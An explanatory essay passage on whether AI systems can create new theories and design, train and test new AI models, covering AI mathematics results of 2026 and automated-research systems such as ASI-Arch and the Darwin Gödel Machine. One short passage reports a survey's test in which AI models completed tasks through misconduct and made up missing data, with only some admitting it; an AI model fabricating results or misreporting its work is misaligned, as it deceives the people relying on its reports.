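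It is also unclear how sharp Boden's boundary is. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued that transforming a style of thought amounts to exploring a larger space, the space of possible styles. If he is right, enough search could in principle produce new concepts, and the barrier would be the amount of computation required. But that space is so vast that searching it would be hopeless without some sense of where to look, and people can't explain where their own sense comes from.

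### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this ability by training an AI model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. In general relativity, mass curves space and time, and planets and light follow the curves. The test has an advantage over research on open problems because the examiners already know a very good answer.

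The AI would have plenty to work with. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had noticed that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces of any number of dimensions. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allowed. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.)

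The examiners could score the AI's theory by checking its numerical predictions. General relativity gives, without adjustment, the 43 arcseconds per century of precession in Mercury's orbit that Newtonian gravity leaves unexplained. It also predicts that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein's 1911 figure, published before he had the full theory, was 0.83. An AI that only repeated the published figure would therefore predict about half the correct bending.

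Leaked knowledge is the most obvious danger. Old books survive in later editions with modern introductions, and scanned archives contain wrong dates. Developers who fill gaps in the training data with text from a present-day AI model would introduce a century of later physics. Even with a clean data set, the developers know the answer and might unconsciously choose a training procedure that favours it.

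Hindsight in the question is harder to remove. Asking an AI to "find a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity" gives away part of Einstein's achievement, because few physicists in 1911 thought gravity was the problem to work on. The examiners could instead ask the AI which part of physics most needs a new theory and let it continue from its own answer, but they would then have to mark answers they had not planned for. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and was simpler than Einstein's, but it gets Mercury's orbit wrong and predicts no bending of light. An AI that produced Nordström's theory would have done first-rate physics by the standards of 1912, but it would not have found the theory the examiners were looking for.

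The test is also biased towards failure for reasons unrelated to creativity. There is far less text from before 1911 than today's AI models train on, and a model trained on too little text would do badly at any task. Academic groups have trained small language models entirely on old text, mostly as tools for historians, but if one of those failed, it would be weak evidence about larger systems. A success would be strong evidence if the examiners could rule out that later text had leaked into the training data. Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and even a perfect rediscovery would be only the first kind. It would show that an AI could match one exceptional physicist, but the research-based definition requires better theories than the experts have.

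### The mathematics of 2026

Research on open problems avoids leaked answers because nobody knows the answers yet. In 2026, AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics, and nearly all of the results are theorems.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a disproof that Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* credits to AI. The conjecture, which took its current form in 1939, concerns polynomial rules that move each point of a space to another point. Roughly, it holds that if such a rule multiplies every tiny volume by the same nonzero factor, then it never sends two different points to the same place. With u = 1 + xy, the counterexample sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

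- u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The rule doubles every tiny volume and mirrors it, yet it sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), as anyone can check by hand. People posed the question, and the answer is a theorem of the simplest sort, a single example that disproves the conjecture. The example doesn't by itself explain why the conjecture fails.

The much more famous Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which the function equals zero) govern how the prime numbers thin out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from some well-understood ones at the negative even integers. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee asked Claude, the company's AI model, to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. Claude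 failed, but it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros have the right real part, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%, according to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) documents one stage of that work with an annotated transcript of a single Claude agent working for three and a half hours. Another Claude agent, not a person, had told it to develop a particular idea. The agent found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way that its instructions had not suggested. Anthropic wrote the annotations, and the transcript omits the agent's private reasoning, so it can't show where the new approach came from. But the agent did more than carry out a human plan. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific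 American that the August work seemed to contain a real new idea. The result is still a theorem, a better bound on a quantity that mathematicians had been bounding for generations.

Two of OpenAI's results are theorems about theories that people made. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and in September OpenAI released a proof that a solution of the equations can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Yang–Mills theory, which two physicists proposed in 1954, underlies the modern account of the forces inside atomic nuclei, and in October OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory exists, meaning it has a sound mathematical foundation. Neither result replaces the theory it concerns. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* notes that the existence of Yang–Mills theory hardly matters to many physicists, because its predictions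 already match the data.

Both claims have raised questions about what exactly OpenAI proved. The Navier–Stokes result comes with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen showed that this code does not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its AI models may have found two different proofs. On Yang–Mills, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's claim is extremely misleading. The official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes weak existence proofs that do not also establish further properties, and he holds that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. He questions the value of the theorem but does not argue that it is false.

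OpenAI also released 722 mathematics papers at once in October. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, reports that about 45% of them came with some Lean code and that OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error. According to a passage of the post that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. As of mid-November, nobody had checked the whole collection systematically. The papers are therefore a mixture of verified theorems, partly verified ones and unverified claims, and most of them answer questions that people had already asked.

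On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Their volunteers confirmed that Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, states the hypothesis correctly and that Alpöge's code compiles. Two independent tools then confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that his own check of all 175,187 files, which also cover a more general hypothesis, succeeded.

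People supplied a lot here, including the question and Mathlib. Alpöge also chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he doesn't fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the mathematician Steven Strogatz described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". A human rival, the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo, was also close. He had already shared a 900-page draft proof written without AI, and other mathematicians were still working through it in late November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

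The proof establishes a theorem, but it is not yet clear whether it also contains the beginnings of a theory. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the problem would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, which are roughly what Boden calls transformation and combination. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, no new kind of mathematics was necessary. He compares Claude's approach to the deep search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. But he warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated his analysis of the proof automatically, so his comparison is a guess. Few people have digested the proof, and it could still turn out to contain a new concept.

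Zador recalls that Tao said in October, five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, that the problem was still beyond current AI. If one of the world's best mathematicians can misjudge what a problem requires, then an expert's belief that a problem needs a new concept is weak evidence that AI can't solve it. The expert may be wrong about needing a new concept, so if an AI does solve the problem, that is also weak evidence that it invented one.

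### Judging a theory that no human team could have produced

People could judge an AI's theory by its predictions even if they couldn't follow the theory itself. British astronomers tested general relativity this way in 1919, though few of them had mastered its mathematics. They measured the bending of starlight near the Sun from photographs and compared it with the 1.75 arcseconds predicted by general relativity and the 0.87 given by a Newtonian calculation. For an AI's theory, the AI and the best human teams would each write down their predictions before the experiment, and evaluators would check whose were closer to the results.

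This method can't distinguish a theory from an extremely good fitted prediction, because a huge neural network that explains nothing might predict just as successfully. Evaluators could make it harder to succeed without a theory by testing predictions under conditions far from any existing data, where the harbour master's curve would fail and Newton's account would not. But if the network predicted best there too, its predictions alone would give them no reason to deny that it was the better theory.

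Proof checkers play a similar role in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean depends on a small core program, the kernel, which checks each step against basic logical rules. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in another. If Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a person could therefore be nearly certain that the hypothesis is true without understanding any of the proof.

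Many mathematicians find that unsatisfying. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that Alpöge's proof does not answer it. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from, by which standard Claude's argument is not a proof. That definition seems too strict for proofs, whose first purpose is to establish that something is true. It suits theories better, because they are largely meant to explain. Mathematicians already reward explanation separately from truth. Emily Riehl says in Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* that they celebrate new proofs of old theorems almost as much as proofs of new ones.

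An explanation can also improve after the discovery. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein reports passed every check. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original, a large gain in simplicity in five days. Understanding has come more slowly. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, and its draft of 22 November still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. In a lecture quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Tao argued that mathematicians should put more value on digesting results until a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

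Evaluators could directly test how well an AI's theory explains its subject by teaching it to researchers. One group would learn the AI's theory and another the best human theory, and both would then try to solve new problems without the AI's help. If the first group did better, the AI's theory would have explained something to them. This test would not work for a theory that no person can learn. Other AI systems could be taught instead, but people would then have to trust that the teaching was honest or judge the theory by its predictions. People could establish that such a theory was more accurate than theirs, and perhaps wider in scope, but not how well it explained anything.

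### Trial and explanation in machine learning

If the definition refers to theories of machine learning, expert teams are in one respect easy to outperform, because the field has made much of its progress without such theories. Genewein and colleagues note that improvements in training efficiency have come largely from many small changes, and less from a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Researchers usually find these small changes by trial and error.

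Explanations of why a method works often come after the method itself and are sometimes wrong. In 2015 two Google researchers, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers during training. It made training much faster, and they thought this was because it stopped each layer's inputs from drifting as the earlier layers changed. In 2018, when batch normalisation was already widely used, a team at MIT added noise that made the inputs drift more, and the networks still trained well. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, published a paper in 2020 on variants of one of its components. He attributed the success of his best variants to "divine benevolence" and offered no explanation for why they worked.

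In 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi said at machine learning's main conference that the field had become alchemy, meaning that its methods worked without anyone knowing why. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, replied that engineering often comes before theory, and that people built steam engines before they had thermodynamics. LeCun was right about the order, but thermodynamics then let engineers calculate the maximum possible efficiency of any steam engine, which they could not have learned by tinkering.

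In machine learning, theory has improved design in a few cases. When developers enlarge a network, the best step size for training usually changes, and searching for it at full scale takes too much compute. Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI analysed mathematically what happens as a network's layers become infinitely wide, and derived a way to set up networks so that the best step size stays nearly the same at every width. In 2022 they tuned a network with 40 million parameters and used the settings on one with 6.7 billion. The tuning used about 7% as much compute as training the large network once.

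A theory can save even more compute. Suppose a full training run takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a laboratory wants to compare fifty settings. Testing all fifty at full size would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a theory guarantees that the best setting for a network with a hundredth of the parameters, trained on a hundredth of the data, is also best at full size, each trial takes a ten-thousandth of the compute, so all fifty take 0.5% of one full run. A pattern fitted to past results could save as much while it held, but nobody would know in advance where it would stop holding.

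So a laboratory can make a better AI model without a better theory, but it has to run more trials. AI systems that do research might find explanations that people have missed, or they might run trials with so little human labour that nobody bothers to look for explanations.

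## What it means to design, build, train and test a new AI model from scratch

The long training run is one part of making a new AI model. Before the run, researchers choose a problem, try changes to the training recipe on small networks, estimate which gains will hold at full size, and prepare the data and software. Afterwards, they train the network further, test it and decide what to try next. An AI that meets the research-based definition has to do all of this better than expert teams. Several published systems already do parts of it, mostly at small scale and towards goals that people set.

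### From a question to a small experiment

Researchers might start a project by asking why their language model misses facts in the middle of long documents. Such questions come from test results, users' complaints and other laboratories' papers. Researchers could list hundreds of faults in any current model, but some will disappear with more compute, others are beyond present methods, and many hardly matter. It may take a year to find out that a question was bad. An AI working alone would have to draw up the list of faults itself and discard most of it.

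Then someone proposes a change to the recipe. The researchers might suspect that the problem lies in attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Doubling the text then only doubles the work, but the memory can lose details. One possible change is to add a second memory for recent text. Before proposing it, a researcher has to find out whether anyone has tried it, and she needs some reason to expect it to work, because she can test only a few of her ideas.

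She tests it by training two networks of perhaps 100 million parameters, one with the change and one without. Both need the same data and compute and equally careful tuning, because a badly tuned network is easy to beat. Scores also vary with the random starting values. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 points, so a gain of 1 point could easily be chance. Averaging four runs of each network reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.35 points.

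Such repeats take few resources when the networks are small. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates very roughly that running one trial takes a thousand times the resources for an AI model with 30 billion parameters as for one with 124 million. At the larger size, an AI doing research alone would have to decide which results are worth repeating.

It would also have to report its failures honestly, which current AI models do not always do. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a test that gave seven AI models tasks they could complete only through misconduct. The models failed the test in 34.2% of cases. When the data they needed were missing, all seven made some up, and only some admitted it.

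### Why a gain at small scale may vanish

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate from smaller runs how a change will do at full size. A common formula for the loss is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, A is the initial size of the loss that compute can remove, and α is how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a formula like this to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

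Researchers judge a change by comparing the new recipe's curve with the old recipe's curve. In the made-up example below, both recipes have E = 1.7, and C is in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The old recipe has A = 2.0 and α = 0.10, and the new one has A = 1.8 and α = 0.09.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with the old recipe | Loss with the new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.96 | 2.89 |
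| 10²² | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.97 | 2.00 |

The curves cross at about 4 × 10²² FLOP. A researcher who ran only the smallest experiment would adopt a recipe that makes the full-size model worse. A researcher who also ran the next size up would see the lead shrink from 0.20 to 0.07 and might suspect that it would not last at full size.

Real gains in small networks shrink in larger ones for several reasons. A small network trained on little data benefits from built-in assumptions that a large one can learn for itself. In 2020 a Google team compared two designs for recognising images. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together, whereas transformers have to learn this. The convolutional networks did better after training on about a million images, but the transformers overtook them after training on 300 million. Some other changes help only because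 they compensate for a badly chosen step size, and some use operations that run slowly across thousands of chips. A large network can also become unstable in ways that small ones do not.

A change may also help a large network even if it does nothing for a small one, and a laboratory that drops every idea that fails at small scale will miss such changes. An AI designing new models would need to judge which changes to test at a larger size despite a poor first result. Few researchers have much experience making this judgment, because few have seen the results of many large runs.

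### Data, code and the large run

The training data for a large language model are mostly text and code written by people, increasingly mixed with text from other AI models. Developers remove duplicates, filter out low-quality material and choose the proportions. A larger share of mathematics, for example, may improve a model's reasoning but weaken its Norwegian. Developers also have to remove the questions they plan to test the model with, or its scores will partly reflect memorized answers. An AI in charge of the data would have to predict the effects of these choices from small training runs and notice which kinds of text are missing.

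The training code spreads the network's arithmetic over thousands of chips. Its worst bugs let the program keep running. For example, if a bug lets the network see the word it is supposed to predict, the loss falls sharply but the network learns nothing useful. AI models already write much of the code in some laboratories. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted as of May 2026. An AI working alone would also have to decide what the code should do and recognise when a result is too good to be true.

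During the large run, hardware fails often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these stops. Sudden jumps in the loss require more judgement. Google's engineers saw about twenty of them while training the language model PaLM in 2022. Each time, they restarted from about a hundred steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no jumps when the network was trained on them from a different state, so bad data alone did not explain the problem. The people running the training must weigh days of lost work against the risk that the network never recovers, often without knowing the cause.

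### Post-training, testing and the next question

Post-training covers the later stages of training, in which a language model learns to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. The developers choose the examples of good answers and decide what to reward, and a careless choice can teach the model something they did not intend. In *EvoMaster* (2026), an AI agent post-trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer difficult multiple-choice science questions. The first version scored zero on a sample of twenty because it had learned to copy the instruction instead of answering. The agent identified the problem and fixed it by changing the format of the training examples. The final version scored 30.13% on the full test, but guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so the model had learned very little science.

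Testing starts with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a scoring method. A benchmark that the developers used to choose the recipe will overstate how good the model is, so they need fresh problems too. They also need to look for faults that no benchmark covers, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the user says. An AI testing its own new models would have to invent these tests, and it might have the same faults it was looking for.

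A disappointing result may mean that the idea is wrong, the code has a bug, or the network was too small to show the benefit. Researchers have to decide whether to continue, and they can lose a good idea by giving up too early or waste years by persisting. An AI without human help would have to make this decision repeatedly and use it to choose its next question.

### Four meanings of "from scratch"

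Researchers usually say that they trained a network from scratch when its weights (parameters) started out random, so none of its abilities came from the parameters of an earlier model. The phrase could also mean that the AI built the model without any human-written code, without human research ideas, or without human data, chips and funding.

The research-based definition compares the AI with teams of experts, so it makes sense to judge "from scratch" by how those teams work. They train models from random weights, but they use programming languages and operating systems that other people wrote. Requiring an AI to rewrite all that software would test something no laboratory does. Human experts also use other people's ideas, and a language model trained on human writing can't avoid doing the same. An AI without human data, chips or funding would need its own mines and chip factories. Requiring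 that would test economic independence, which has little to do with skill at research.

The definition therefore plausibly requires an AI that can build a new model from untrained weights, starting with only what an expert team would have: published ideas, existing software, data and a computing budget. People would not contribute any other code or ideas, including the idea of what to work on. The AI could still reuse weights from an earlier model to save compute, as laboratories sometimes do, if it could also build the new model without them.

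Under a looser reading, people could pick the problem and score the results. That would describe current systems better, but it would credit the AI with human judgement that often decides whether a project succeeds.

### Altered models and new ones

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on new data, and post-training is largely fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model has new weights and may behave very differently from the original, but most of its knowledge comes from the earlier training. Without the original model, developers would have to repeat that training to make the fine-tuned one.

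In distillation, a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher network. The student may start from random weights and have a new architecture, so it is trained from scratch in the usual technical sense. But much of what the student learns comes from the teacher, and a laboratory that only distils other people's models will usually produce weaker ones.

A scaffold is the program around an AI model that turns it into an agent. It contains the instructions, the tools, the memory and the rules for when to stop. A better scaffold can greatly improve an agent's results without changing the model's weights, so building one produces a new agent but not a new AI model.

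Neural architecture search, in which a program searches for network designs automatically, can produce a network that is new but mostly conceived by people. Suppose that engineers design a network with twenty slots and list five possible components for each. Among the 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) combinations, the program might find one that no person would have tried, but it cannot propose a sixth component or a twenty-first slot. An AI that writes the network's code freely can explore far more designs, though its task may still restrict it to one small part of designing and training the model.

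### Searching for a better attention layer

ASI-Arch, which a mostly Shanghai-based team presented in July 2025, searches freely within one such part. It tries to improve DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of three AI roles. A "Researcher" reads summaries of earlier designs and writes the code for a new one, an "Engineer" trains it and fixes errors, and an "Analyzer" explains the results for the next round. The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet on the system's combined criteria. It then retested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, and 105 reached what the paper calls state-of-the-art results. The team trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters.

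The best of the five averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, 0.97 points above DeltaNet's 51.04%. That gain is nearly three times that of Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, which beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. The weakest of the five beat DeltaNet by 0.07 points.

These differences are small for networks of this size. Changing the random starting values or the order of the data can move accuracy on a benchmark by 2 to 4 points, although an average of 14 benchmarks moves less. The results table gives each design one score and no margin of error. Picking the best of several designs also favours lucky ones. If all five were no better than DeltaNet, and chance moved each average with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the five would still score about 0.6 points higher than DeltaNet on average. All five did beat DeltaNet, which counts in their favour, but a single unlucky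 run of DeltaNet could produce the same result.

Another reason for caution is that the rankings of designs differed between model sizes. Gated DeltaNet, a later human-designed version of DeltaNet, beat the original by 0.94 points at 340 million parameters but lost to it by 0.58 points at 1.3 billion, on a somewhat different set of benchmarks. Either its advantage vanished with scale or the tests are too noisy to detect it. The ranking of ASI-Arch's own designs changed too. The design with the best benchmark score at 20 million parameters led Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points at that size but by only 1.28 at 340 million. The best design at 340 million had led Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 points at 20 million.

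The new designs are also slower. The five finalists process 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet in training, and they use more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every design on the same number of tokens, which doesn't account for these differences. Given equal training time on the same chips, DeltaNet would have trained on more text. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a similar but fairer search, in which architectures that need more compute get fewer training tokens. Sixteen AI researchers based on GPT-6 Astra propose the designs at 150 million parameters.

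The experiments were tiny compared with the training of a leading AI model. ASI-Arch used about 20,000 GPU-hours in all, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the chips that developers use for training. Dividing by 1,773 gives about 11 GPU-hours per experiment. The search itself took only about half the total, so a typical search experiment needed fewer than 6. Suppose that each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, around 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. The higher figure then comes to

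11.3 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, its leading model of 2025. That is 30 million times as much. This comparison overstates ASI-Arch's compute, because tiny networks leave most of a chip idle. By the 6 × N × D rule, training 20 million parameters on a billion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about one four-billionth of the Grok 4 figure. The final runs, with 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens, took about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. In the made-up example above, the new recipe still looks better at that size and loses its lead only with 300 times as much compute.

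People chose linear attention and DeltaNet, wrote the scoring formula, supplied the data and much of the software, and condensed about 100 papers into 150 notes for the system to consult. An AI model traced 51.7% of the design ideas to those notes, 38.2% to the system's own experiments and 10.1% to neither. Among the 105 successful designs, only 6.6% of the ideas came from neither source. This classification is crude, and human researchers might not have a much higher share of original ideas. The notes also turned out to need little human work. In a shorter trial, notes gathered by an AI model led to a slightly better final score than those selected by people, though the gap was smaller than the difference between two repeat runs.

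The paper's first version was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and compared the 106 designs it then reported to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. A forum post, *ASI-ARCH*, calls the tone "pure hype" but expects the system to help a small team work through many ideas. That seems about right, since ASI-Arch conceives, builds, trains and tests new designs for one component without help during the search, but its results don't show that any of them would improve a full-size model.

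### Data, learning rules and faster code

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, from an overlapping team, that works on more of the process of building a model. It reports the same 1,773 rounds, 105 architectures and benchmark scores as the ASI-Arch paper, but it gives the training data for the final networks as 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. The lower figure fits the number and size of the training steps listed in the ASI-Arch paper.

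ASI-Evolve also wrote cleaning instructions for each category of training text, such as medicine or mathematics. For each category, it tried the instructions on 500 documents, scored a sample of the results, and revised the instructions. The team then trained networks with 3 billion parameters from untrained weights, on 500 billion tokens each. The cleaned text raised the average score over 18 benchmarks from 40.17 to 44.13, compared with 42.42 for the best human-made data set tested. Much of the gain came from tests of knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the score rose from 27.49%, barely above guessing, to 46.13%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the score fell by about 3 points.

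Each of these runs took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, far more than any of the architecture experiments. Training Grok 4 took over 50,000 times as much. The result is stronger evidence than a gain of one point on a small network, but people chose the collection of text and decided that cleaning it was the problem to solve.

The system's third task was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has a network answer the same question several times and rewards the better answers. In 300 rounds, ASI-Evolve found ten algorithms that beat GRPO on an AI model with 4 billion parameters. When the team tested them on a model with 14 billion parameters, only three gave significant improvements in every field tested. The best result on the 2024 questions of an American school mathematics competition rose from 20.00% to 31.67%, or from an average of 6 correct answers out of 30 to 9.5. The new learning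 algorithms were used to fine-tune existing models, not to train new ones from scratch.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, improves many kinds of programs, including those that train AI models. A language model changes a program, an evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve made an important piece of matrix-multiplication code for the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if that code had taken up about 5% of the training time. The company says that such work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Google Cloud says that a better way of scheduling data-centre tasks, also found by AlphaEvolve, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute.

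On a training run the size of Grok 4's, a 1% saving would free enough chip time for about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 170 times ASI-Arch's entire compute budget at the throughput assumed above. The saving also takes effect in the real training run, so nobody has to extrapolate. But the faster code calculates the same thing as before, so AlphaEvolve sped up training without proposing a different AI model.

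AlphaEvolve's users supply the goal. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer starts by providing expert instructions, an initial program and the evaluator. Writing these can be most of the work, because deciding how to score a good answer often takes much of the thinking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would steer it to valid solutions.

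### Improving an existing model or the program around it

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own scaffold, starting from a simple programming agent that could run commands and edit files. The system picks an agent from its archive and shows that agent records of its own past attempts. The agent then suggests a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit programs, even if it performs worse, because a poor version may later lead to a good one.

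After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and a way to review several attempts. Changing one's own code is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. Consistent with this, the system outperformed a version in which the original agent made all the changes.

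The Darwin Gödel Machine made no new AI model, because its underlying language models stayed frozen. Zhang and colleagues say such agents could in principle rewrite their training code and train new models, but they leave this to future work because of the compute required. People also set the benchmarks and the procedure for choosing which agent to modify, and both stayed fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some later systems can also edit their own procedure for making changes.

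A team at Amazon built A-Evolve-Training, which changes the weights of an existing model. It post-trained a version of Nvidia's Nemotron with 30 billion parameters to solve logic puzzles for a public competition. In each of four rounds, one agent repeated the standard recipe to measure the noise, seven others tried different changes, and another read the results and rewrote the plan for the next round. The score rose from 0.80 with the starting recipe to 0.86, which placed 8th among roughly 4,000 entries and was one point behind the best human entry. An earlier version with separate agents for data, training and testing did not work.

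In the third round, the agents raised the score on their internal test to 0.93, but the competition score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The system concluded that the internal test had become misleading. In the next round it looked for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the competition score, and it reached 0.86 with an internal score of 0.89. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about how to do the research, which is more than optimisation. They may be right, but people had written permanent rules that told the planning agent to trust the competition score over the internal one and to watch the gap between them, so the system had a description of this kind of problem before it found one.

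People also supplied the trained network, the data pipeline, and working code for training and evaluation. The campaign happened once, with one network and one competition. Shi and colleagues also ran the same system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but claim only that the loop ran to completion at those sizes.

### How far people are out of the loop

In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu classify work of this kind by what the system improves and who checks the improvement. The system may improve its behaviour while in use, its weights through training, the evaluator that scores its work, or the research process itself. A person may review every change, people may audit the outcome of an automatic score, or the system may approve and apply its own changes without review. Nearly all the papers in the survey combine an automatic score with some human auditing. Chen and colleagues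 consider A-Evolve-Training the closest published system to a fully closed loop.

The survey acknowledges that both axes treat the goal as given. A system can therefore run for weeks without human review while working on a problem that people chose and framed.

| System | What it improved | Did it train networks from untrained weights? | What people fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | one component of the architecture | yes, up to 1.3 billion parameters | topic, starting design, scoring formula |
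| ASI-Evolve | the same component, training text, a learning algorithm | yes for the component and the text, up to 3 billion parameters | the three problems, starting methods, tests |
| AlphaEvolve | code that training and data centres use | no | starting program, evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's own scaffold | no | language models, first agent, benchmarks |
| A-Evolve-Training | a post-training recipe | no | trained network, working code, competition, permanent rules |

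None of the five chose its own problem. One reason is that automated improvement works best where a program can score the result. Chen and colleagues rank the possible signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers, software tests, AI judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. They find that the strongest demonstrated improvements go with the most reliable signals, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Similarly, 31 of the 45 self-improving systems in a census by *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) improve against a target that a machine can check, such as an answer key.

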